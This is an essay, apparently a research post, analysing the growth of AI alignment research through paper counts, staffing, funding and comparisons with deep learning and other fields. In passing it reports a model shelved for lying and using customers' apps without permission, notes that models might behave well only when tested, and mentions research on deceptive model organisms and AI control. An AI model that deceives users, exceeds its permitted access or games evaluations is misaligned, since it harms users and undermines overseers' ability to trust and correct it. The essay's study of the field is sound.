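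This decision came about six weeks after the dispute over the preparedness team, so OpenAI could still stop a launch after the reorganisation. It also shows why the authority of alignment researchers matters as well as their number. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that models like GPT-6 Astra must pass before employees can use them internally. A small team whose test can block a model may affect products more than a large team that only advises.

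But shelving the model also made business sense, because customers would not want to leave an AI agent unsupervised if it lied and used their apps without permission. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the company went without a new top model for perhaps a month. A harder test would be deciding whether to shelve a model that customers liked and that failed only on a risk they would never notice.

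Companies can also have other motives for delaying releases. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a real effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but that more of its researchers would have left without the August slowdown. Outsiders hear more often about releases a company stops than about those it approves despite doubts, so the number of delays is weak evidence of how strict the company usually is.

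In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow its most advanced development unless the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz also thinks the document understates how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. A company has good reason to understate this to investors, so Anthropic's release decisions are better evidence of how much it will sacrifice.

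### Is company research the most useful kind?

The case for company research is that it can change the models people use. OpenAI argues that AI companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that much of this work has to be closely tied to building and releasing models. A university group may find a better way to train a model to be honest, but it usually can't test the method on an unreleased model or add it to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Company research also has more influence on other researchers. In data from Strauss and colleagues, generative AI papers from companies average about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for papers from universities, after adjusting for shared authorship.

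Strauss and colleagues object that companies study the problems that matter to their business. They found that company safety research increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing, and paid less attention to harms that appear once people use a product. Only 4% of company papers covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. Companies have the records of how people use their models, and they may not want to publish results that would hurt sales or attract regulators.

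Commercial pressure is only part of the explanation, since just 6% of the university papers dealt with these subjects. Universities have less reason to protect a product, but they lack the companies' data. The growth in alignment papers is harder to interpret because Strauss and colleagues count training models with human feedback as alignment. This training makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer, so companies would do much of it even if they weren't concerned about the risks of very capable AI.

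Company work counts as extra effort on alignment only if the company wouldn't have done it anyway. Training an agent to follow instructions has an immediate commercial payoff, so donors have little reason to pay for it. Methods for supervising systems much more capable than today's, or theories that would matter if current training methods stopped working, may not earn anything for years. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It says that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research, and that independent groups should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

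## Comparing alignment with deep learning and other fields

The number of AI safety papers is growing faster than the number of deep learning papers did in the late 2010s. The number of staff at safety organisations, however, is growing at about the same rate as the number who work on capabilities, or a little more slowly. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI models, trains networks with many layers of simple units on large amounts of data. It is an appealing comparison for alignment because it moved from the margins of AI research to the centre within a few years, though a popular new method may grow very differently from research on a problem.

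### Choosing a fair comparison

People remember deep learning because it succeeded. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists several other machine learning approaches that faded rapidly around 2014, including support vector machines, boosting and Bayesian networks. Someone looking for a thriving method a few years earlier could easily have chosen one of these.

A study can also go wrong by including only fields that declined. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, examined 1.46 million preprints on arXiv, whose authors tag each paper with one or more of 175 fields. They found that a field's share of all preprints rises and then falls along a Gumbel curve:

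G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z − e^(−z)), where z = (t − α) / β

Here t is the time since the field's first paper, α is the time of its peak, and β sets how long the rise and fall take. The curve fitted 66 of 72 fields. But the researchers had kept only fields with at least ten years of data, a single peak, and at least three years of data on each side of it. These rules removed 103 fields, including any whose share was still rising when the data ended in 2018. Every field left in the sample had already peaked, so the study doesn't show that alignment will soon peak.

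A comparison also needs to use the same measure and definition for both fields. BellardiaLemonus searched for the exact phrases "AI safety" and "deep learning" in work from 2000 to 2022. For every safety result, there were 392 deep learning results on arXiv, 853 on Google Scholar and 1,586 on OpenAlex, so the ratio varied fourfold by database. In the conference tracker, one in 24 papers since 2019 is about safety. Some of that difference comes from the tracker's later dates, but the phrase search also misses many safety papers because they never use the phrase "AI safety".

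The stage of growth matters when comparing fields because small fields can easily double. Nine extra papers would have doubled the tracker's safety count for 2019 but raised its 2025 count by only 1%.

### Deep learning after 2012

Research on neural networks goes back to the 1950s. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos explain in *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) that the approach became practical only when researchers had large labelled datasets from the web and powerful graphics chips.

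The turning point came in 2012, when a network named AlexNet achieved a much lower error rate than its rivals on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) write in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that this surprised most machine-learning researchers, who had thought deep networks took too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance. In 2013 supporters of deep learning founded ICLR, a conference devoted to it, which became one of the three most influential in machine learning within a few years.

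Deep learning then spread well beyond computer science. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, papers using deep learning and AI have grown faster than total output in all four broad domains of science. Papers using linear and logistic regression, two older statistical methods, stagnated or fell behind.

BellardiaLemonus estimated that arXiv results grew by 48% a year for deep learning and 51% for AI from about 2015. But the deep learning results followed a roughly cubic curve, so their percentage growth was falling. A cubic curve that grows by an average of 48% a year from 2015 to 2021 grows by 72% in the first year and 33% in the last.

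Conference growth since then fits that slower pace. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of about 29% a year. These totals cover all of machine learning, but by 2019 much of that was deep learning.

Company headcount grew faster than the number of papers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, though those figures include staff who do no research. Klinger and colleagues found that the strongest centres of deep learning research tended to be in regions that also had related industries. In the early years, new places could still become leading centres, but by 2018 this seemed to be getting harder.

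Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly to deep learning. Their slowness to adapt gave less established researchers an opportunity, even though nobody senior had left. Researchers who stayed close to their old topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work was cited less.

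### The early years side by side

We could date the start of alignment research to 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field a technical agenda. Alignment would then have been three years old in 2019, when safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at the three conferences. At the same age, in 2015, deep learning already had its own conference, and rival methods were fading.

Ten years after AlexNet, arXiv searches gave about half as many results for deep learning as for AI. Safety's share at the three conferences is 8.3% ten years after *Concrete Problems*. The measures differ, but deep learning clearly made up a much larger share of AI research at the same stage.

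The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is another possible starting point, since it gave researchers outside the AI companies a capable system to study. The number of safety papers grew by 149% a year over the first three years after the release, compared with 109% a year from 2019 to 2025. Choosing 2022 as the starting point therefore makes alignment look faster than choosing 2016 does.

Alignment also developed in a different order, with funding coming before conference acceptance. Bao and colleagues note that grant panels usually accept a new approach later than conferences do. Private donors were already funding alignment research in 2014, but the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers in 2019. People were therefore paid to work on alignment for years before it showed up in conference counts, which makes its later growth in papers look more sudden than it was.

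### The two fields today

The next table compares safety with other research, using the same kind of measure within each row. The arXiv figure for safety includes interpretability and explainability, and comes from BellardiaLemonus, whose running total for these topics rose from 999 results to 1,557 during 2021. The figures for the comparison fields in the third row come from ETO, and I converted them from five-year growth to yearly rates.

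| Measure | Growth per year, safety | Growth per year, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv search results, to 2021 | 56% | Deep learning 48%, AI 51% |
| Papers at three conferences, 2019–2025 | 109% | All accepted papers 29% |
| English-language articles, 2018–2023 for safety and 2019–2024 for the rest | 33% | Large language models 58%, AI in medicine 26%, autonomy 22% |
| Staff, 2022–2025 for safety and about 2021–2025 for capabilities | About 30% | Capabilities 30–40% |

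Safety research on arXiv grew only slightly faster than deep learning before 2022. Afterwards, safety research at the conferences grew far faster than machine learning as a whole. Among all English-language articles, broadly defined safety research grew faster than work on medicine or self-driving systems but much more slowly than work on language models.

The capabilities figure is a rough guess by a commenter on McAleese's 2025 headcount. The commenter cited OpenAI's tenfold growth since 2021, Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripling, and the number of machine-learning papers doubling about every two years. Tripling in four years is growth of 32% a year, and doubling every two years is 41%.

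The commenter compared this with McAleese's 21% for safety staff and concluded that capabilities research was growing faster. But the 21% comes from a curve fitted to data since 2010, while the capabilities figures cover about four recent years. If we instead use the 30% estimated earlier for safety staff between 2022 and 2025, safety either keeps pace with capabilities or falls behind by about 7% a year. At that rate, safety staff would still have shrunk by about 27% a year relative to the total staff of OpenAI, one of the fastest-growing companies.

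### Gaining papers while losing people

Safety's share of papers can grow while its share of people shrinks because researchers outside the safety organisations write most of the safety papers. Between 2019 and 2026, safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose by 8.0 percentage points. Papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder account for about 1.1 of those points, and papers without such a link account for the other 6.9. This split assumes that the papers whose text the tracker could not retrieve are like the rest.

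To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 machine-learning researchers each write one paper a year. A hundred of them work at safety organisations and write only about safety, and 1% of the other researchers' papers are also about safety. The safety organisations then employ 1% of all researchers, and 2% of all papers are about safety. Over the next three years, the whole field grows by 35% a year and the safety organisations by 21%, so the organisations' share of researchers falls to 0.7%. But if 6% of the other researchers' papers are about safety by then, the share of all papers that are about safety rises to 6.7%.

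Company secrecy has a similar effect. A company that publishes little may hire more capabilities researchers without publishing more papers, in which case safety's share of papers would overstate its share of the work.

Alignment's actual share of AI research also differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by papers or dedicated staff, which affects how neglected the field appears. The 604 technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list equal less than 1% of the 84,000 to 103,000 academics that a 2020 essay estimated were working on AI. That comparison mixes years and omits companies' capabilities researchers, so the true share may be even smaller.

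### Benchmarks and products

Deep learning had advantages that alignment may lack, including a tradition of shared benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces this tradition to the defence agency DARPA, which had the authority and money to make it the norm. Such a benchmark consists of a prediction task, a standard dataset, a scoring method and a public leaderboard. Researchers train models on one part of the data and test them on another, so a model can't do well just by memorising the answers.

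ImageNet's annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as a showcase for deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without ImageNet, deep learning might have taken many more years to be accepted. Deep learning carried a stigma, and people changed their minds only after it produced striking results on a test that everyone understood.

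ImageNet was also useful because methods that classified photographs better were often better at other tasks. Alignment has no test with a comparable record. Researchers can measure how often an attack makes a chatbot give a forbidden answer, but nobody knows whether a good score today predicts how a much more capable system will behave. A sufficiently capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

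Deep learning also led to products whose sales paid for more research. Klinger and colleagues call it a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, because many industries can use it. A hospital can use deep learning to read scans, but has little reason to do alignment research itself. Alignment research addresses a problem that comes with AI systems, so its growth depends more on whether developers, governments and donors choose to pay for it.

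The best reply is that alignment researchers now run experiments on real models, and almost all safety papers use automated metrics. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about alignment, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

I think this reply is right about part of the field. Attacks on chatbots and methods for training them have clear scores and immediate uses, so they could grow much as deep learning did. Work on systems more capable than today's lacks both clear scores and immediate uses. The mathematical study of idealised agents has barely grown at the conferences.

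Better benchmarks could widen that gap. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks suited deep learning because its scores improved reliably with larger models and more data. Researchers who needed high scores to publish had a strong reason to refine proven methods instead of inventing new ones. A popular alignment benchmark could likewise draw thousands of researchers to one approach while work on other approaches shrank.

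### Modelling a new field as an epidemic

Studies of other fields can show which parts of deep learning's history were unusual. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted a model of infectious disease to six fields. In this model, S is the number of people who might take up a new topic, E the number who are learning it, I the number who publish on it, and N everyone in the model, including those who have stopped. Leaving out one term that was close to zero for most of the fields, the equations are:

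dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

Λ is the rate at which new people become available, β measures how effectively active researchers attract others, 1/κ is the average length of an apprenticeship in years, and 1/γ is how long a person stays active. At the start, when almost everyone could still join, the number of active researchers grows at a continuous rate r that satisfies (r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ.

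For quantum computing, the estimated apprenticeship was 2.4 years, and the equation gives growth of about 66% a year. Halving the apprenticeship, with everything else unchanged, would raise growth to about 116% a year. A longer apprenticeship therefore lowers the growth rate as well as delaying each person's first paper.

The researchers also found that the number of new papers each year was proportional to the number of new authors raised to a power that differed between fields.

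| Field | Apprenticeship, years | How new people became available | New papers if new authors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | In proportion to the field's size | ×2.6 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | In proportion to the field's size | ×2.5 |
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | In proportion to the field's size | ×2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | About 160 a year | ×2.2 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.4 | About 140 a year | ×1.8 |
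| Prions | 4.5 | About 470 a year | ×1.7 |

Quantum computing, like alignment, had a long, slow start. Physicists discussed it from the late 1960s, but it took off only in the mid-1990s, after theorists found algorithms that would beat ordinary computers and experimenters built the first small demonstrations. Before then, doubling the number of new authors only doubled the number of new papers. Alignment, too, was a small theoretical subject until researchers had capable models to experiment on.

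Bird flu and prion research also resemble alignment research in that public danger drove much of the interest in them. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as BSE ("mad cow disease"). Research on them grew during the BSE scare, but by the late 1990s it was short of money and beginning to slow. The model fitted both fields best with a constant yearly supply of potential researchers, while in the two technological fields the supply grew with the field. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt that concern about a danger produces exponential growth by itself.

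The relationship between authors and papers is also a check on alignment headcounts. Safety papers at the three conferences grew by 109% a year. Even with quantum computing's relationship, the steepest of the six, the number of new authors would have had to grow by about 71% a year to produce that increase. That is more than twice the growth rate of safety staff, which again suggests that staff lists miss many of the people entering the field.

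These models are better at describing the past than at predicting the future. They have nine adjustable numbers, including the starting sizes of the groups, and can fit almost any smooth curve. To fit quantum computing, the researchers also had to switch on recruitment in 1990, which nobody could have known to do in advance.

An earlier study, *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005), had better evidence about how people joined. It used letters, lecture notes and interviews to trace the spread of Feynman diagrams, a way of organising calculations in particle physics. More than 80% of the early users in each country were graduate students or postdocs. Senior sceptics could slow the spread, as Lev Landau did in Moscow when he banned discussion of the diagrams in his seminar. Like the history of deep learning, this suggests that alignment will grow mainly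 through students and junior researchers, even if many senior people remain unconvinced.

### When exponential growth stops

The historian Derek de Solla Price was one of the first to measure the growth of science. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), he counted papers in physics and in the theory of determinants and matrices, a narrow branch of mathematics. The total number of papers on determinants doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to 1880. After that, it rose by roughly the same number each year.

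Extending the earlier trend would have given a very bad forecast. Price's formula gives about 1,160 papers by 1880 and about 71,000 by 1950. Holding yearly output at its 1880 level gives only about 6,000 by 1950.

Price suggested that a field grows exponentially while researchers explore new territory, because each discovery encourages others. In his account, when the most active research moves elsewhere, the field stops attracting extra people and a steady group carries on. He warned against generalising from two examples and noted that the boundaries of any field are hazy.

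Price counted the running total of papers, so his straight line means the number published each year had stopped growing. Safety papers show no sign of this yet. A straight line on a chart of yearly papers or current staff would mean a much milder slowdown.

Later, in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Price argued that science as a whole grows along a logistic curve and must eventually level off. The book is known for the remark that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now, which follows from steady exponential growth. By the same reasoning, if the number of alignment staff has grown by 30% a year, more than half joined within the past three years.

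The growth of science as a whole has not levelled off. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found that the total number of publications had grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. The growth rate varied, and its changes coincided with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. They still consider Price's argument plausible, because people and money are limited. A small field can grow much faster than this by drawing researchers from larger ones, but only for a while. If safety's share of conference papers kept growing at its 2019–2025 rate, it would pass 100% in just over five years.

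### How often fast growth continues

A base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases, avoids having to choose one famous field for comparison. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) used citations to sort about 40 million papers into roughly 100,000 clusters, each representing a community working on one problem. It classed a cluster's growth as exceptional if the cluster's share of all papers rose by at least 8% a year over three years, counting from its previous peak. Total output was growing by about 2% a year, so a cluster needed about 10% more papers each year to qualify.

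They made two maps of science with different clustering methods. The table covers clusters with at least 20 papers in the year of the forecast.

| Years since the cluster's peak share | Grew exceptionally after 2013, first map | Grew exceptionally after 2015, second map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 23% |
| 1 | 7% | 8% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| More than 5 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| All clusters | 4% | 6% |

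A cluster at its highest share so far had about a one in five chance of three more years of exceptional growth. Clusters that had been declining for a few years almost never recovered.

CSET applied the method to more recent data and found 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but only 4,187 that it expected to grow exceptionally over the next three. Among clusters with a substantial amount of AI research, the numbers were 4,124 and 597. That is about 8 clusters forecast to grow exceptionally for every 100 with fast past growth in all of science, and 14 in AI. These ratios exaggerate how often growth stops, because the criterion for the forecast is stricter than the one for past growth. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, which considers only clusters with at least 20 recent papers, the share forecast to grow exceptionally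 is 3% to 4%.

Forecasts for individual clusters are often wrong. Klavans and colleagues aimed for a standard from storm forecasting, under which about one in three warnings is correct and forecasters miss about half of the storms. Their method met that standard in six of nine broad fields of science and ten of eleven computing disciplines.

The safety share at the three conferences has risen every year since 2021, so one in five is a reasonable starting point for alignment. But alignment has grown much faster than the 8% threshold and is much larger than a typical cluster, so the figure needs adjusting. The biggest adjustment is for the growth of AI itself. If the three conferences kept growing by 29% a year and safety only held its present share of them, those safety papers' share of all science would still grow by about 26% a year. Alignment could easily count as an exceptionally growing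 field without growing faster than capabilities research.

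## Working out what has driven the growth

Safety papers multiplied mainly because language models gave AI researchers something to experiment on and gave companies a product they had to control. Grants did more to expand safety organisations than to increase the number of papers, though earlier grants funded some of the ideas and training that later authors used.

In 2022 McAleese predicted that the field would keep growing for three reasons: funding would rise, interest would spread as powerful AI seemed more realistic, and problems would become easier to study as existing systems became more like the ones people worried about. Events since then suggest four more. These causes differ in when they would produce growth and who they would bring into the field.

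| Possible cause | How it would work | When growth should come | Who should join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Grants pay for salaries and computing | A year or more after grants rise | Staff and trainees of funded groups |
| Interest | More people believe that AI could be very dangerous | Gradually, as AI improves | People worried about catastrophe |
| Easier problems | Researchers can experiment on real models | When capable models become available | Experimental machine-learning researchers |
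| Visible progress | ChatGPT shows everyone what models can do | From 2023 | Students and researchers from other parts of AI |
| Warnings and government institutes | Official concern makes the subject respectable and creates jobs | From late 2023 | Evaluators and policy staff |
| Commercial need | Companies need models that follow instructions | When companies start selling language models | Company staff, and people who want their jobs |
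| Relabelling | Old research counts as safety once it uses language models | As AI research moves to language models | Nobody new |

### The jump in 2024

The best test of what has driven the growth is the jump between 2023 and 2024, when safety's share of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. Silva and Oduro found almost the same jump at ten conferences, from 1.5% to 4.0%.

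Conference papers appear long after the work begins. The three conferences took submissions for their 2023 meetings between September 2022 and May 2023, and for their 2024 meetings a year later. If a project takes four to nine months, researchers began the 2023 papers between about December 2021 and January 2023, and the 2024 papers between about December 2022 and January 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, near the end of the first period and just before the start of the second.

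Any effect should show up sooner in preprints, since authors can post them as soon as they finish. A 2026 search of arXiv found 427 safety preprints from 2022, 890 from 2023 and 2,191 from 2024.

| Year | Growth in safety preprints | Growth in safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22% | 55% |
| 2023 | 108% | 110% |
| 2024 | 146% | 266% |
| 2025 | 74% | 101% |

The number of preprints began to grow much faster in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. The number of conference papers also grew faster that year, but from a very small base, and its big jump came in 2024.

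The timing is a problem for any explanation that relies on government institutes, because Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, two months after the first of the 2024 deadlines. Other possible causes came too close together to separate by timing. Within nine months of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and well-known researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction.

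The suddenness of the jump doesn't require an unusual cause either. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked five large conferences from 2017 to 2025 and found that AI topics generally change in abrupt steps.

### From theory to experiments

Before language models, alignment researchers had few systems worth experimenting on, so much of their work was theory. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of those papers hardly changed. Its share fell because far more experimental researchers than theorists joined the field, not because theorists switched to experiments.

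The new work also suited people with ordinary machine-learning skills. About 38% of the safety papers examine a model's internal computations and 21% design attacks. A student can do either kind of work with a downloaded model, without first learning decision theory or forming a view about superintelligence.

In the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI professor recalls being surprised by how few AI researchers took up alignment out of intellectual curiosity, given how many basic problems it offered. The professor writes that practical work on existing models grew slowly and then surged from 2020. Models such as GPT-3 could clearly do more than most users could get them to do, which made alignment look like a real technical problem.

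In that account, the surge starts earlier than it does in the conference counts. The three conferences still accepted very few safety papers in 2022, so having a suitable model to study was not enough. GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI, and using it well took skill. By mid-2023, researchers could download a capable chat model and inspect or attack it on their own computers.

AI research as a whole was moving to these models too. *Brainrot* (2026) counts papers at leading conferences on generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text and images. It finds about 900 in 2022 (15% of all papers) and about 9,000 in 2025 (50%). Safety's share at the three conferences rose from 1.0% to 6.1% over those years. It would have reached only 3.2% if safety had grown at the same rate as generative AI.

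By this estimate, the move to generative AI accounts for a little under half of the increase in safety's share. The rest came from a rise in safety's share of generative AI research, which almost doubled between 2022 and 2025. The true rise in that share was probably bigger, because the calculation counts every safety paper as a generative AI paper, which was less often true in 2022.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, also links the growth in safety publications since 2016 to the spread of deep learning, but presents this link as an assumption.

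Most of the growth in safety papers probably came from more people writing them. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of active authors explains nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers, and most of the growth between 2022 and 2025, even though AI writing tools spread in those years. These findings cover all of computer science, but safety would have to be a very unusual part of it for a sevenfold rise in two years to come from the same people writing more.

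### What companies needed

According to the memoir, other researchers became interested in alignment mainly because it was commercially useful. Companies wanted language models that did what users asked, and alignment researchers had already developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety technique. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and it also made chatbots far more helpful.

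The most useful topics grew first, as we would expect if usefulness drove the growth. Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023 and 1,010 in 2024, while those on the internal mechanisms of models rose from 81 to 125 to 257 over the same years. The search exaggerates the difference somewhat because it includes the name of a training method that didn't exist before 2023.

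Company research had a similar focus. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. None was mainly about AI control or the risks of many AI systems interacting.

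Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons for a company to study safety: its reputation, regulation, and making its products more useful. Human feedback makes a chatbot more useful, and it also helps the company's reputation because the chatbot is less likely to offend. They expected slow progress without outside support on three topics where these incentives are weak: multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

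The conference record mostly supports this. Silva and Oduro count 398 papers on alignment training up to 2025, but only 19 on multi-agent safety and 3 on model organisms. But Anthropic has since published several prominent experiments with deceptive models, so companies don't study only what helps sales. Strauss and colleagues also found hardly any company research on the safety of AI agents up to March 2025, even though companies were already selling agents by then.

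The three companies appear on at most a tenth of safety papers, so commercial need must have driven growth largely through researchers elsewhere. Students who can make models behave as intended are easier to employ, and professors who study the method behind every chatbot have a large audience. Commercial need is a weaker explanation for the growth of interpretability. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and readily leads to papers. Its growth probably had more to do with how easy it had become to study than with what companies needed.

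### How much of the growth is relabelling

Under Silva and Oduro's rules, researchers who study privacy or attacks on models can start being counted as safety researchers just by switching to language models. For example, methods for training on private data count as ethics, but extracting private data from a language model counts as safety, so a privacy researcher could move from one category to the other within a single project.

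By a rough calculation, relabelled robustness research explains at most about two-fifths of the jump in safety's share. About a quarter of the safety papers attack models or defend them against attack, which is the topic with the most obvious predecessor. Even if every such paper in 2024 was relabelled robustness research and none in 2023 was, safety's share would still have doubled without them, from 1.5% to 3.0%. Relabelling probably explains much less than two-fifths, because some of the 2023 papers were about attacks too.

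Work on attacking or constraining models made up 60% of safety papers by 2025. Under the harsher assumption that the same share of the 2024 papers was relabelled, and again none in 2023, safety's share would have risen only from 1.5% to 1.6%. This assumption is implausible because it treats all alignment training and all safeguards for chatbots as old work, but the jump does depend heavily on whether research on controlling chatbots counts as new. Over the longer period from 2020 to 2025, removing 60% of the papers from the final year and none from the first still leaves growth of 72% a year.

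Silva and Oduro found that as the number of safety papers grew, more of them treated safety as a main concern. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the growth, that authors added token mentions of safety as the subject became fashionable. If they had, safety should have become a side issue in more of the papers that Silva and Oduro's first pass selected.

Relabelling can hide growth as well. RLHF is now a standard part of building a chatbot, and people who improve it may never mention alignment. A count of safety papers will miss some of their work, even though it builds directly on alignment research.

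### Interest and public warnings

Many AI researchers supported safety research long before they worked on it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and a strong majority wanted the field to prioritize safety research. In 2021, less than 1% of the papers at the three conferences were about safety. Some respondents may have been thinking of safety more broadly, but their support clearly didn't lead many of them to change topic.

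AI experts still had limited knowledge of the older alignment literature after the jump. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Only 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and most had rarely come across more specialised ideas such as scalable oversight. If worries about superintelligence had brought most of the new authors into safety, these ideas would probably have spread further. However, the sample is small and covers AI experts in general, not the new authors specifically.

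Interest may matter more for younger people. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. The memoir describes a period when students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time, as had happened in the early days of deep learning. When the professors changed their minds, these students could start publishing quickly, which would make the growth look more sudden than the change in opinion behind it.

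There is little good evidence on why people joined the field. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, but these took place in February and March 2022, so they can't show what attracted people after ChatGPT was released.

The memoir also reports that established researchers began to express serious fears of human extinction in 2021, and more so in 2022. Its author initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and credits it with spreading that concern. The statement came early enough to influence some of the 2024 papers. But the author has an obvious reason to think it mattered, and the topics of the papers suggest a smaller effect. Researchers worried about extinction would probably study loss of control or dangerous capabilities, and only about 1% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers cover those topics.

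The same evidence counts against part of Silva and Oduro's own explanation. They argue that AI companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and so which research they can fund and publish. Those frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but almost none of the papers cover those topics. Official concern is easier to see in jobs, because the new public bodies employ many of the non-technical staff at recently founded groups.

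### What grants did

New philanthropic money can't have triggered the jump, because Open Philanthropy's grants had barely grown by 2023 and the FTX Future Fund had collapsed. If the number of papers had depended directly on grants, growth should have slowed in 2024.

The conference tracker also found no link to a safety funder or organisation for most of the papers. Even if its search missed half of all links, more than two-thirds of the 2026 papers would still have none.

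Studies of other sciences also suggest that grants are an expensive way to make researchers change topic. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow subject. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to what the funder wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

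Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate the price of changing their research direction. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for changing their research by 30%, measured by how much new projects differ from earlier ones. At that price, the entire $111 million counted for AI safety in 2024 would have paid for a change of that size by about 28 scientists.

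The biomedical comparison overstates the cost of switching topics in AI. A biomedical laboratory may need new equipment, staff and samples, while a machine-learning researcher may need only a different model and new prompts. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, also found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense.

According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists were far more likely to apply for a grant when its subject was close to their previous work, and the amount of money mattered much less. Language models brought safety research closer to what many AI researchers already did, so many of them could now work on safety with a small change of direction and no grant.

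Grants had a larger effect through people and ideas. For example, the training programme MATS, which depends on philanthropic funding, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its first full programme, according to its *Summer 2022*. It has since had 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, with over 17,000 citations in total, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. Of the alumni who graduated before 2026, 75% work in AI safety or security.

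MATS estimates that an additional fellow costs $40,800, so training all 631 at that price would have cost about $26 million. These are the programme's own figures, and it chooses people who are already keen, so many would have entered the field anyway. The citations are better evidence of an indirect effect, because they show other researchers using work that donors helped fund.

Funding a research agenda doesn't guarantee that others will take it up. From 2021 to 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to Redwood Research, which developed the field of AI control. Companies and government institutes now use ideas from AI control, but papers on it are still rare at the three conferences. RLHF, which came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, spread much further, and both companies soon had commercial uses for it. Early grants seem to have led to many more papers where the ideas were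 also easy to test or sell.

### The 2026 incidents and shorter forecasts

The first reason Coefficient Giving lists for making larger and faster grants is that forecasts now put the arrival of powerful AI sooner. The head of its AI safety grantmaking has shortened his or her own forecast because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and the revenue growth of AI companies. Coefficient has created a team to plan for the possibility that powerful AI arrives within a few years.

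Coefficient has also changed how it makes grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Of all the grants over $20 million it has made to reduce catastrophic risks, more than half date from 2026. Some of the money is meant to increase hiring directly. Epoch AI, for example, plans to roughly triple its capacity.

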